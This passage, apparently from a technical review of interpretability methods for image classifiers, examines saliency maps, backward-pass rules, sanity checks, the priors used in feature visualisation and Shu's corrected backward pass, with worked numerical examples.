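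Sixt and colleagues explain why the pictures these methods produce depend so little on the seed, the vector that starts the backward pass. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so the seed can change only the strength or sign of the picture.

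Suppose every layer multiplies by the matrix with columns (2, 1)/3 and (1, 2)/3. The seeds (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two, and 0.9997 after four. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) keeps the two signals at right angles however many layers apply it.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the signals converge. They placed two random vectors at a late layer, propagated both backward with the same rule, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Most of the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In the small network, the median for the z⁺ rule differed from 1 by less than a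 millionth.

SSIM between the pictures for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the two explanations under the z⁺ rule were practically identical.

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested that passed. It compares the input with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass. When they separated the positive and negative chains, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative terms cause the failure. Guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet need a separate explanation because they apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward passes are not products of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for these two methods, and their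 own results agree with it.

### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images biases the weight-randomisation test. An image of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. Similar saliency maps before and after randomisation then reveal little about the saliency method.

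They therefore built tasks in which the relevant object was known. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Each network reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the true gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave different pictures for random networks.

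Yona and Greenfeld's result disproves the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. It does not show that the method can distinguish between classes or channels within one network, because they compared networks trained on different tasks, whose early layers may have learned to filter out different objects. Their results are therefore compatible with the seed experiments of Sixt and colleagues, which keep the network fixed. Yona and Greenfeld also present example pictures as evidence, not similarity scores.

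*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a different criticism of the test. As summarised in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), it argues that randomising from the top tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations continue to dominate the picture. Zheng and colleagues dispute this explanation. They compared pictures from the largest 10% and smallest 10% of nonzero activations in VGG-16, and the difference between the two disappeared in the higher layers.

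Their own account extends the argument of Nie and colleagues to several modified rules and requires only that the random weights favour no direction. In another experiment, they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, and the pictures lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, but deleting weights can create the zero and non-overlapping columns that the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes.

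Zheng and colleagues found that these pictures resembled the input more closely in a random VGG-16 than in the trained one, although a random network has learned nothing about which information to use. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the pictures generally show the input information a network uses in its decision. The details that training removed, such as the leaves and branches around a bird, may be informative, but the rest could remain simply because no layer filtered it out.

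Researchers still use the test and its results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a new image classifier, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists guided backpropagation as its example of "sanity-check failure".

### Copies from an exact gradient

It would be convenient if only altered rules copied the input, but an exact energy gradient can do so too. Take a single copy of the four filters from the earlier example and the same patch, (3, 1). After the ReLU the layer's response is (4, 2, 0, 0). With this response as the seed, the unmodified backward pass gives

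4 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1) = (6, 2)

which is exactly twice the patch. No one has trained these filters or changed the ReLU rule. A large set of random Gaussian filters does the same on average. Zheng and colleagues observed something similar in VGG-16: when they used a middle layer's own activations as the seed, the picture nearly reproduced the photograph, and it was closer to the input than the pictures from any of the modified rules.

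The copy comes from adding many channels together. The first filter alone gives (4, 4), which has no contrast, and the second gives (2, −2). Neither resembles (3, 1), but their sum, (6, 2), is exactly twice it. Shu trains his corrector to make channel pictures add up to something like the photograph, but summing the pictures from random filters may produce the same likeness. The signal from a single deep channel also returns through many earlier channels and can pick up outlines from them, regardless of what the deep channel computes. Sharpness and likeness to the input are therefore not evidence about the channel. A better test is to change only the seed, as Sixt and colleagues did.

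## What optimised visualisations take from priors and from unnatural inputs

A backward pass draws only on the photograph and the network, but activation maximisation also relies on an image prior to keep the picture recognisable. In the simplest form, the search looks for the image x that maximises

response(x) − λR(x)

where R is a penalty on unnatural images and λ is its weight. A pattern in the result may owe its presence to either term.

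If an image has three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and a channel's response is x₂ − x₁, the third pixel has no effect on the response. Maximising the response without a penalty gives (0, 1, x₃), where x₃ keeps its random starting value. If we subtract half the sum of the squared pixels from the response, the best image is (0, 1, 0), a thin bright line. If we instead subtract half the sum of the differences between neighbours, |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂|, the best image is (0, 1, 1), the border of a bright area. The response is 1 in each case, so the penalty alone determines whether the image shows a line or a border.

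In an optimised visualisation, the closest equivalent of filled-in structure is a pattern that the response doesn't determine. We can test for this by editing the pattern out of the finished picture, running the network again and checking whether the response falls. This test doesn't show which part of the method added the pattern, so we also have to change the prior and repeat the search.

### Penalties and frequencies

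The second penalty in the example, total variation, favours smooth regions, so it alone could produce a patch of even colour with a clean outline. Repeating the search with several values of λ and several random starts would show whether it did. If the patch turns into noise as λ falls, while the response stays as high, the channel did not contribute to the patch.

Another kind of prior changes how the search describes the image. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. The Fourier transform F lists each wave's *magnitude*, or strength, and its *phase*, which fixes where its crests fall. Olah and colleagues search over this list instead of over pixels, with

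x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts and w is larger for broad waves. Under plain gradient ascent, w enters once in the gradient and again in the image, so a wave's growth is proportional to w². Tripling its weight makes it grow nine times as fast. Soft, broad blobs of colour could therefore come from the weights. To check, we can change w, run the search to the same response and see whether the blobs change width.

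This method works less well on recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) produced pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. The older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this problem. Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting the broad waves stops working when a model is very deep.

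MACO fixes each Fourier magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. Experiments on human vision suggested this design by showing that people recognise objects more by phase than by magnitude. MACO needs no regularisation weight λ, because every image it can produce has the same natural magnitude spectrum.

The fixed spectrum can also force structure into the picture. An image of two pixels (a, b) has two waves, with magnitudes |a + b| and |a − b|. Suppose these average 4 and 2 in photographs. MACO can then produce only (3, 1), (1, 3) and their negatives. A channel that responds to a + b would respond just as strongly to (2, 2), but MACO can't produce that image, so its result includes contrast that doesn't affect the channel. In a full-sized picture, this could appear as fine texture in places where it isn't needed to activate the *unit* (whatever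 single response the search maximises, such as a channel's total or a class score). Such texture could be detected by blurring it and checking the response, or by repeating the search with a smoother spectrum.

The same constraint can also hide patterns that a unit does respond to. If a unit responds most to uniform stripes, its ideal image has nearly all its energy in a few spatial frequencies, and the average spectrum rules out such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal what a model uses, including spurious cues. They also provide a transparency mask, based on gradients averaged over the whole search, that fades out regions where the gradients were small. The mask can hide leftover texture, but it doesn't change what the search produces.

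### Transformations

Most methods apply several random alterations, including jitter, before each step, so they maximise the average response over the altered copies. MACO only adds noise and takes random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average.

Crops can encourage repetition because many of them would miss a single object in the middle of the picture, so placing copies everywhere raises the score. A field of dog faces may therefore reflect the cropping rather than a unit that responds to several dogs. If larger crops give fewer and larger faces, the cropping is responsible. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which presents a method that starts from a photograph, offers some support for this explanation, since using only small crops in its experiments produced tiny unwanted patterns.

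The crops and noise also move the picture away from what excites the unit most. Fel and colleagues removed them one at a time from MACO, for class scores of the transformer FlexiViT. With both in place and no mask, the average class score was 5.05. It rose to 8.18 without the crops, and to 11.7 without the crops or the noise. The pictures also became less like photographs, as their FID, a distance between two sets of images in the features of a trained network, rose from 208 to 325. Making a picture look natural can therefore leave it far from the unit's maximum.

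Resemblance to photographs is also a doubtful measure of success. On FlexiViT, MACO's pictures were closer to photographs than those of the older Fourier method, with an FID of 231 against 250. Fel and colleagues left generators out of this comparison because a learned prior forces pictures to look natural and so guarantees a good score. That objection also applies to MACO, though less strongly, because MACO takes its spectrum from natural images. It applies less to their transfer test, which measured how often six other classifiers identified the class each picture was made to show. For pictures made from a ResNet, VGG-16 identified the class in 90% of MACO's and 20% of the Fourier method's. The pictures therefore contain features that several networks associate with the class, though these networks may share the same spurious cues.

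### Generators and reference photographs

A generator is the strongest of these priors. The search adjusts the generator's input z, and the picture is its output, G(z). The generator can add plausible fur, and it may also draw a whole dog for a unit that responds only to the ear. The eyes and muzzle would then come from the prior alone. Erasing them and measuring the unit's response would show this, as would repeating the search with a generator trained on other images. Fel and colleagues regard it as impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. That is fair for the picture as a whole, but too strong for any one pattern, which we can test by erasing it.

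*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the generator with a set of real photographs. It optimises a picture to match the distribution of the photographs' activations in each channel, rather than to maximise a response. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, they are the photograph patches that excite it most.

To compare distributions, the method sorts the values. Suppose a channel has the values (5, 1, 3) at three positions of the picture, and the sorted values of the references average (0, 2, 6). The largest value in the picture should be 6, the middle one 2 and the smallest 0, so the target is (6, 0, 2), and the loss is the mean squared difference, 1. The loss discourages endless repetition, which would give a channel too many high values. But moving the three values to other positions would not change the loss, so the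 method has little control over layout. Görgün and colleagues report that the method loses local detail and that its pictures of a Persian cat and a husky had unrealistic structure.

Any pattern that the reference photographs share could come from the prior alone. If every photograph of a cow includes grass, the visualisation will tend to include grass, whether or not the class score depends on it. References with other backgrounds would show whether the grass came from the prior.

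For a class in ResNet-50, the published loss includes neither the class score nor the final layer that computes it. If the references stayed the same, replacing that layer's weights with random numbers would not change the picture, which is a serious weakness by the standard of the weight-randomisation test. The picture shows what the earlier layers detect in photographs with a given label, rather than what raises the class score.

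Görgün and colleagues address part of this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. They do this for inner units and also tried it on classes. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted picture shows only the cap and the colour of the spores, not the stem. This suggests that the stem came from the photographs and that the classifier does not rely on it. However, the correction requires accurate relevance scores, and Sixt and colleagues found that some relevance rules produce scores that barely depend on the unit.

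ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the method's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, recognised 66.6% of the method's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The method's pictures therefore resemble the intended class, as expected, because they were fitted to photographs of it.

In a more direct test on 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit responds more strongly to its visualisation than to one of the 50 photographs that excite it most. It was 0.56 for their method, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. So, at least with these settings, the two methods designed to maximise the response usually produced images that excited units less than the best photographs did, probably because the priors and transformations constrained the optimisation.

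### Starting from a photograph

All these pictures mix what the search added with what was there at the start. *Feature Accentuation* describes a search that begins from a real photograph x₀ and maximises

response(x) − λ‖F_ℓ(x) − F_ℓ(x₀)‖

where F_ℓ(x) now stands for the features of x in a chosen layer ℓ. Each step applies 16 random crops with noise, and it treats the photograph in exactly the same way as the picture. Subtracting x₀ from the result gives an image of everything the search added. In the three-pixel example, starting from (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) with λ = 0 leads to (0, 1, 0.6). The difference is (−0.3, 0.4, 0), which is correctly blank at the pixel that the channel ignores.

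The choice of penalty layer strongly affects what appears. If the penalty applies to the pixels, the search finds faint changes spread over the whole image that a viewer can't interpret. A penalty in a deep layer lets distortions through, while one in an early layer concentrates the changes on details that already matter to the unit. So the added structure that the subtraction isolates depends jointly on the unit, the penalty and the crops. Comparing the differences for several penalty layers would help to separate these three influences.

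The difference between the original and optimised photographs is also easy to misread, because a large change does not mean that the original contained the feature. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and raised the class scores that it inhibited most, including "school bus". The search added school-bus features to the iguana, though the network had found none in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already excites the unit as much as possible would hardly change. The researchers therefore add a mask that marks where the unit responded in the original photograph, scaled against many other photographs so that a weak response remains faint.

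### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same features?

A visualisation can show a pattern that the unit responds to and still mislead, if the picture excites the unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible in principle. They altered the classifier Inception-V1 so that the visualisations of its class units showed arbitrary images or those of other classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%. In ResNet-50 they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

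Such an alteration requires access to the model, so it is weak evidence about networks nobody has tampered with. But an auditor who receives a model from someone else can't assume its visualisations are accurate.

The more important test by Geirhos and colleagues used an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same features as photographs of cats, in the middle layers as well as at the end. They chose ten classes at random and used the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten visualisations of each class unit. They passed these through the network, along with the ImageNet validation photographs that it classified correctly. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images.

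They scale the result so that 1 is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. For example, if these averages were 0.30 and 0.20, and visualisations had a correlation of 0.22 with photographs of the same class, the score would be (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of those layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to a visualisation of "cat" than to a photograph of a flower, an aeroplane or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is inevitable because the search forces the visualisation to excite the class unit at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

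To check whether any unusual image would do badly, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two reference averages with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard models, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, activations were still more similar between two photographs of the same class from either dataset than between ImageNet photographs and visualisations. A moderate shift away from the training images therefore doesn't explain the result, though they acknowledge that a much larger shift might.

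The test has some weaknesses. It compares activations position by position, across 802,816 values in the largest layer (64 channels of 112×112 positions). A picture with the right features in the wrong places would score poorly, and visualisations often scatter copies of an object across the frame. The scale also divides by the gap between same-class and different-class correlations, which is very small in layers where the two are almost equal. Geirhos and colleagues dropped only the layers where the gap was below 0.01, and they smoothed the curve over seven layers.

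Even so, only a large error would produce scores near 0 across most of the network, so the finding is good evidence that these visualisations do not represent the way Inception-V1 processes photographs. It may or may not extend to inner units, other networks or later methods, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

Passing the test would not make a visualisation trustworthy either. In their example, every training photograph of a cow shows grass, and a unit responds to the grass alone. A visualisation of a cow on grass would pass because it activates much the same features as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

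*Feature Accentuation* repeats the comparison for pictures that start from photographs. Averaged over all layers, these pictures were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Part of this similarity comes from the method itself, because the penalty keeps each picture's hidden features close to those of the original photograph. A very strong penalty gave very high similarity in early layers but low similarity in later ones. The result shows that a search can raise a class score while keeping to the features that photographs activate, which the older method failed to do.

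### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a viewer could infer from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function f from images, with all pixel values between 0 and 1, to a response between 0 and 1. The visualisation gives the viewer the exact images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the two response values. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

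The trivial strategy of guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest response is never wrong by more than half the range. Their main theorem states that for many kinds of function, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error.

A one-pixel example shows why. Let f have its minimum, 0, at x = 0 and its maximum, 1, at x = 1. One such function stays at 0 until x = ½ and then rises linearly to 1. Another rises to 1 by x = ½ and stays there. Both give the same visualisations, but at x = ½ the first function is 0 and the second is 1. Any prediction of the response at x = ½ from the visualisations is therefore wrong by at least ½ for one of the functions, and the visualisations don't determine whether that response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

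The table gives the results for each kind of function. "Affine" means a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The middle column gives the worst-case error that no prediction method can avoid, as a share of the range.

| What the viewer knows about f | Unavoidable worst-case error | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; or that it is a neural network, a network that minimises expected loss on some data, piecewise affine, or monotonic | Half | No |
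| It is convex | At least a quarter | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of input | Half, if twice the range is at most L times the distance between the two extreme images | No, under the same condition |
| It is affine in two pixels | Half, if each extreme image has one pixel at 0 and the other at 1 | No, under the same condition |
| It is affine in one pixel, or constant | None | Yes |

The limit on steepness helps only when it is tight. In the one-pixel example, a function that can't rise faster than 1 per unit must be the straight line f(x) = x, so the visualisation determines it completely. A limit of 2 allows both functions above, so the viewer can't tell from the visualisation which one is correct.

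In the affine case, the images that minimise and maximise the response show which weight is positive and which is negative, but not their sizes. Take f = (1 − c)x₁ − cx₂ + c, with c between 0 and 1. For every such c, the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), but the response at (1, 1) is 1 − c, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

A prior can help here. If pixels may take any value and we maximise w·x − ½λ‖x‖², the best picture is w/λ, which displays the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation might make affine functions predictable. The same penalty blanked out the ignored pixel in the three-pixel example, so a prior doesn't always add misleading structure, and what it contributes depends on the function.

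These theorems concern only the worst case, so a single badly predicted image counts as a failure, even if it is not a photograph. The result for neural networks sets no limit on network size, because the proof needs a network large enough to reproduce the two functions exactly. The proof for trained networks chooses a data distribution to suit, so it does not show that training on ImageNet produces units like these. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that training could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens.

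They also tested the theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search and compared this with earlier data on how well people understood each unit. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search were easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the search path departed from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability, and they call the evidence preliminary.

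### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but visualisations may still lead to useful guesses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore, not to confirm a claim, and always alongside photographs that excite the unit. They cite experiments by Borowski and colleagues in which visualisations helped people pick, better than chance, which of two photographs strongly excited a unit, though natural photographs helped more.

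Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 174 people. Each participant saw visualisations of a class unit and two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. Those who saw MACO pictures did better than those who saw pictures from the older Fourier method. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who saw no visualisations. This is better evidence than any resemblance score because the correct answer depended on the network's response. However, the test covered only class units, where the task may mostly be recognising the object.

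The test in *Feature Accentuation* concerned photographs that excite a unit for unusual reasons. Participants chose correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated pictures, 55.9% with the photographs that excite the unit most, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the first two figures. The p-value is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the test divided the data differently.

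More recently, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate pictures and describe them in their own words. *VITAL* did best throughout, and participants' descriptions of its pictures were much closer to the correct class names. But for inner units, participants rated how well each picture matched photographs that excite the unit, which is close to what the method optimises. The study shows that people can recognise what the pictures depict, which is a minimum requirement for forming a hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis would be right.

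Görgün and colleagues visualised the inner units most relevant to the class "pineapple" in ResNet-50, and the images seemed to show groups of fruit. They took this as a sign of overfitting, because many of the training photographs show pineapples in groups. But the groups could equally have come from the reference patches. One could test this by removing the other fruit from photographs of pineapples and measuring whether the class score falls.

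## How means, offsets and normalisation enter the picture

A network's constants are easier to overlook than an image prior, which the user knowingly chooses. The network centres its input, adds a bias in each layer, and subtracts a mean and adds an offset in each normalisation step. A constant has no pattern of its own, but it acquires one when a method multiplies it by a gradient or carries it back through a layer.

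### A shift that the network cancels

The simplest case is a shift of the input that the network cancels exactly, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) studied in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Consider one unit in the first layer. It computes w·x + b, the sum of the pixels times their weights plus a bias. Now add the same image m to every input and change the bias to b − w·m. The unit then computes

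w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is the value it had before. If we change the bias of every first-layer unit in this way, all later layers receive the same numbers as before. The altered network therefore gives the same output for x + m as the original network gives for x.

The gradient also stays the same. By the chain rule, it is a sum over the first-layer units, and each unit contributes its weights w multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that unit's value. The weights have not changed, and neither have the rates, because they depend only on the later layers and the first-layer values, which are the same as before.

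Many methods go on to multiply the gradient g by the input, pixel by pixel, and this breaks the match:

g × (x + m) = g × x + g × m

If m is the same number at every pixel, the extra term is a scaled copy of the gradient, but if m is an image, its shapes appear in the visualisation.

A uniform shift of the input can substantially change the product of gradient and input, as the toy network with the input (3, 1, 2, 5) shows. Its first layer takes differences between neighbours, so the shift cancels without any change to the bias. The energy gradient was (0, −5, 1, 4), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, −5, 2, 20). Lowering every pixel by 1 leaves the channel's response and the gradient the same, but the product becomes (0, 0, 1, 16). The second pixel's value in the product, which was the only negative one, is now zero. Both products add up to 17, so the totals don't show the difference.

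Kindermans and colleagues tested the effect on handwritten digits. They call the network convolutional but describe a perceptron with three layers of 1,024 units, in which each first-layer unit has its own bias. They trained it for ten passes through the data, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built the altered network for inputs shifted by −1, with pixel values between −1 and 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%.

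The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical pictures for the two networks, but gradient-times-input gave different ones. Multiplying by the input blanks any pixel encoded as 0, which is the black background when values run from 0 to 1 and the white strokes of the digit when they run from −1 to 0. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input, a method called SmoothGrad, did not remove the difference.

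*Integrated gradients* refines the product of gradient and input. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. Kindermans and colleagues again got different pictures with an all-zero reference. The pictures matched when the reference was a uniform image set to the darkest value in the data, because the shift then moves the input and the reference by the same amount.

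Subtracting a uniform black reference fails when the shift has a pattern. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* added a faint image of checkered boxes to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The black reference contains no boxes, so they remained after the subtraction and appeared in the picture. A reference that moved with the data, such as the average training image, would avoid this, since adding a pattern to every image also adds it to their average. PatternAttribution, the only attribution method that passed all the paper's tests, similarly derives its reference from the covariance of the data, which does not change when the same image is added to every input.

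In their most striking demonstration, they drew a cat, s, and solved for the shift that would put it in the picture of one chosen digit:

m = s/g − x, so that g × (x + m) = s

They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. Without the limit, the product would have shown only the cat. Even with the limit, the cat was visible in gradient-times-input and in integrated gradients with either reference.

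The uniform shift carries over to convolutional networks, except near zero padding, which the shift does not change. The patterned shifts, the boxes and the cat, carry over less directly because they would need a different correction at each position, and a convolutional filter has one bias for all positions.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must be insensitive to such shifts. This is a reasonable minimum, but passing is weak evidence for a method, since guided backpropagation passes and still copies the input. Failures also need careful interpretation, because the shift has "no effect on the model" only because the altered biases cancel it. Erasing the boxes from a shifted digit would change the first-layer values, so the altered network does depend on them. But every input contains the same boxes, so they cannot help tell a 3 from an 8, and a viewer who sees them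 in an explanation will probably assume that they do.

The same problem arises at an inner layer, where it affects the energy gradient itself. The toy channel's response was h = (1, 4). If we subtract 1 from both numbers and adjust the next layer's bias to compensate, the network's output stays the same, but the seed becomes (0, 3) and the backward pass gives (0, −3, 0, 3) instead of (0, −5, 1, 4). The difference, (0, −2, 1, 1), is the result of backpropagating the flat signal (1, 1). The energy gradient is exact, but it depends on the zero from which the energy is measured. Zero has a natural meaning after a ReLU, where it marks a unit that is off, but for signed responses it depends partly on how constants are divided between the responses and the next layer's bias.

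### Shu's corrected backward pass

Shu deliberately removes and adds constants at several depths in a trained classifier, without changing its weights. An independent researcher, he describes the method in a single-author preprint. He divides the classifier into a stem (its first few layers) and a series of stages, and draws the channels of one stage at a time.

1. He runs the photograph through the network and gives each channel a weight, equal to its average absolute response divided by the total for all channels of the stage. If a stage had two channels with averages of 3 and 1, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.
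2. He takes one channel's response as the seed, with its signs, and sets the other channels of the stage to zero.
3. He multiplies the seed by the transposed Jacobian of the stage. This gives a signal with one plane for each channel of the stage below. A "Local Adjoint Corrector" then applies per-channel normalisation to these planes, with a learned scale and offset for each.
4. He repeats this for each earlier stage. The transposed Jacobian of the stem finally produces three colour planes, which a last corrector normalises in the same way. The result is the channel's picture.
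5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other channels and adds up their pictures, using the weights from step 1.

Without the correctors, step 4 would end at the energy gradient.

Only the scales and offsets are trained. A ResNet-50 has 3,718 of them, covering the 64 planes of the stem, the 256, 512 and 1,024 planes of the first three stages, and the three colour planes. Shu trains them for 10,000 steps to reduce the average absolute difference between the photograph and the weighted sum for the deepest stage. Each step uses eight channels, drawn at random with probability proportional to their energy. Shu then uses the trained correctors for every channel and stage of that classifier.

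The loss includes no image prior, and the correctors have no spatial filters, so no corrector can produce an edge by itself. But the loss rewards any likeness to the photograph, so if an offset at an inner layer produces one, training will tend to keep it, even if it does not depend on the channel.

One of Shu's two reasons for correcting the backward pass is the grid that strides produce. However, a corrector multiplies all the differences within a plane by the same factor, so a grid in that plane keeps the same strength relative to everything else in it. Only a change in how the planes combine further down could weaken the grid.

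His other reason is that a weak signal loses its direction easily. Suppose that something adds an error to a signal, that the part of the error at right angles to the signal is at least as large as the signal, and that the part along it is at most K times as large. Shu proves that the normalised signal then moves by at least

1/√((1 + K)² + 1)

on a scale where two opposite directions are 2 apart. For K = 0 this is about 0.71. The inequality is correct, but it applies to any error, including one that the correctors themselves introduce.

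The last corrector alone determines some features of the finished pictures. It sets the average of each colour plane to the learned offset, whatever the channel or photograph. The weights in step 5 add up to 1, so the weighted sum has the same average. A snowfield and a night scene would therefore produce pictures with exactly the same average colour. The last corrector also sets the contrast of each colour plane. If a channel's gradient is a hundred times stronger in red than in blue, dividing by the standard deviation removes that ratio, and the learned scales replace it with another. So a viewer can't treat the overall brightness or contrast of a channel's picture as a property of the channel, and should be cautious about its colours.

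### Mean leakage

At the pixels, an offset only changes a plane's average. Higher up, it passes through more layers on its way down and may not stay uniform. To see what happens, take a single plane uₖ that arrives at a corrector, and let c be the learned scale divided by √(variance + ε). The corrector's output is

c(uₖ − mean · 1) + offset · 1 = c uₖ + (offset − c · mean) · 1

where 1 stands for a plane of ones. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of the next part of the network gives the signal one level further down:

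uₖ₋₁ = c Jᵀuₖ + (offset − c · mean) Jᵀ1

The first version of the preprint contains this recursion. The term c Jᵀuₖ is the ordinary backward pass multiplied by a number, so it is harmless. The other term is *mean leakage*, the pattern that arises when a constant added or subtracted at an inner layer travels back through the layers below. Shu notes that Jᵀ1 is not a constant vector. If it were, the leak would only change the brightness of the plane, and the next corrector would subtract it.

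The vector of column sums of J is not constant, because some inputs affect the total output more than others. Each entry measures how fast the total output rises as one input rises. An input that feeds only ReLUs that are off has no effect, so its entry is zero. Entries also vary because inputs at the border lie under fewer kernel positions than those in the middle.

Two patterns from the earlier discussion of the backward pass are examples of Jᵀ1. The row (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), which showed how a stride makes a grid, came from sending a uniform signal back through a kernel of ones. The row (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1), which contained an edge and came from the kernel (2, −1), was the gradient of a filter's summed output, which is Jᵀ1 by definition. A leaking constant can therefore produce a grid that is not in the photograph. It can also reproduce the photograph's edges, because these determine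 which ReLUs are on.

The leak does not always appear. If a filter's weights add up to zero and no ReLU is off, Jᵀ1 is zero away from the borders, as it would be for a layer that only takes differences at every position. The leak also vanishes when

offset = c · mean

since the corrector then restores exactly as much as it removed. But c and the mean both change with the photograph and with the channel at the start of the backward pass, while the offset is one number that training has fixed. It can cancel the leak for some signals but not, in general, for all of them.

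The recursion alone does not support Shu's claim, made in a remark in the first version, that the effect is small. The size of the leak depends on the learned offsets, the mean of each plane relative to its standard deviation, and how uneven Jᵀ1 is in the particular network. The leak does not fade as the channel's response weakens. Halving the seed halves the first plane, along with its mean and standard deviation, so the normalised plane stays the same as long as the variance is well above ε. When the variance falls below ε, the normalised signal shrinks but the offset does not, so the leak dominates.

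In the later version of the preprint, Shu drops the recursion and treats everything the correctors do before the last normalisation as a single error, the difference in direction between the corrected signal and the energy gradient. This is a sounder way to account for the total, but it no longer separates the leak from the other parts of the total.

### An eight-pixel example

The preprint gives no numerical example of the leak, so here is one worked out by hand. Let the input be a row of eight pixels,

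(2, −1, 3, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2)

with some negative values, as in an image whose mean has been subtracted. The stem is a plain ReLU. One deeper unit reads the first stem output with a weight of 1 and ignores the other seven. Its response is therefore 2.

With this response as the seed, the backward pass puts 2 at the first stem output and 0 at the rest. The first ReLU is on, so the signal passes through it to the pixels and the raw gradient is

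(2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

This is the right answer for a unit that reads only the first pixel.

Now subtract the mean at the stem output before going on. The plane (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 0.25, so centring changes it to 1.75 followed by seven copies of −0.25. The ReLU mask then sets the second, fourth and sixth values to zero, because those pixels are negative. The picture becomes

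(1.75, 0, −0.25, 0, −0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.25)

Four pixels that the unit never reads now have nonzero values. The centring step subtracted a uniform constant, and the mask then imposed the input's pattern on it.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as a full corrector does, changes the size of these values but doesn't remove the leak. The standard deviation is about 0.66, so with a scale of 1 and no offset the picture is about (2.65, 0, −0.38, 0, −0.38, 0, −0.38, −0.38). An offset of about 0.38 would cancel the leak exactly. The same offset would work for any positive response of this unit, but not for a negative one, which reverses the sign of the mean. A unit that read two pixels would also need a different offset.

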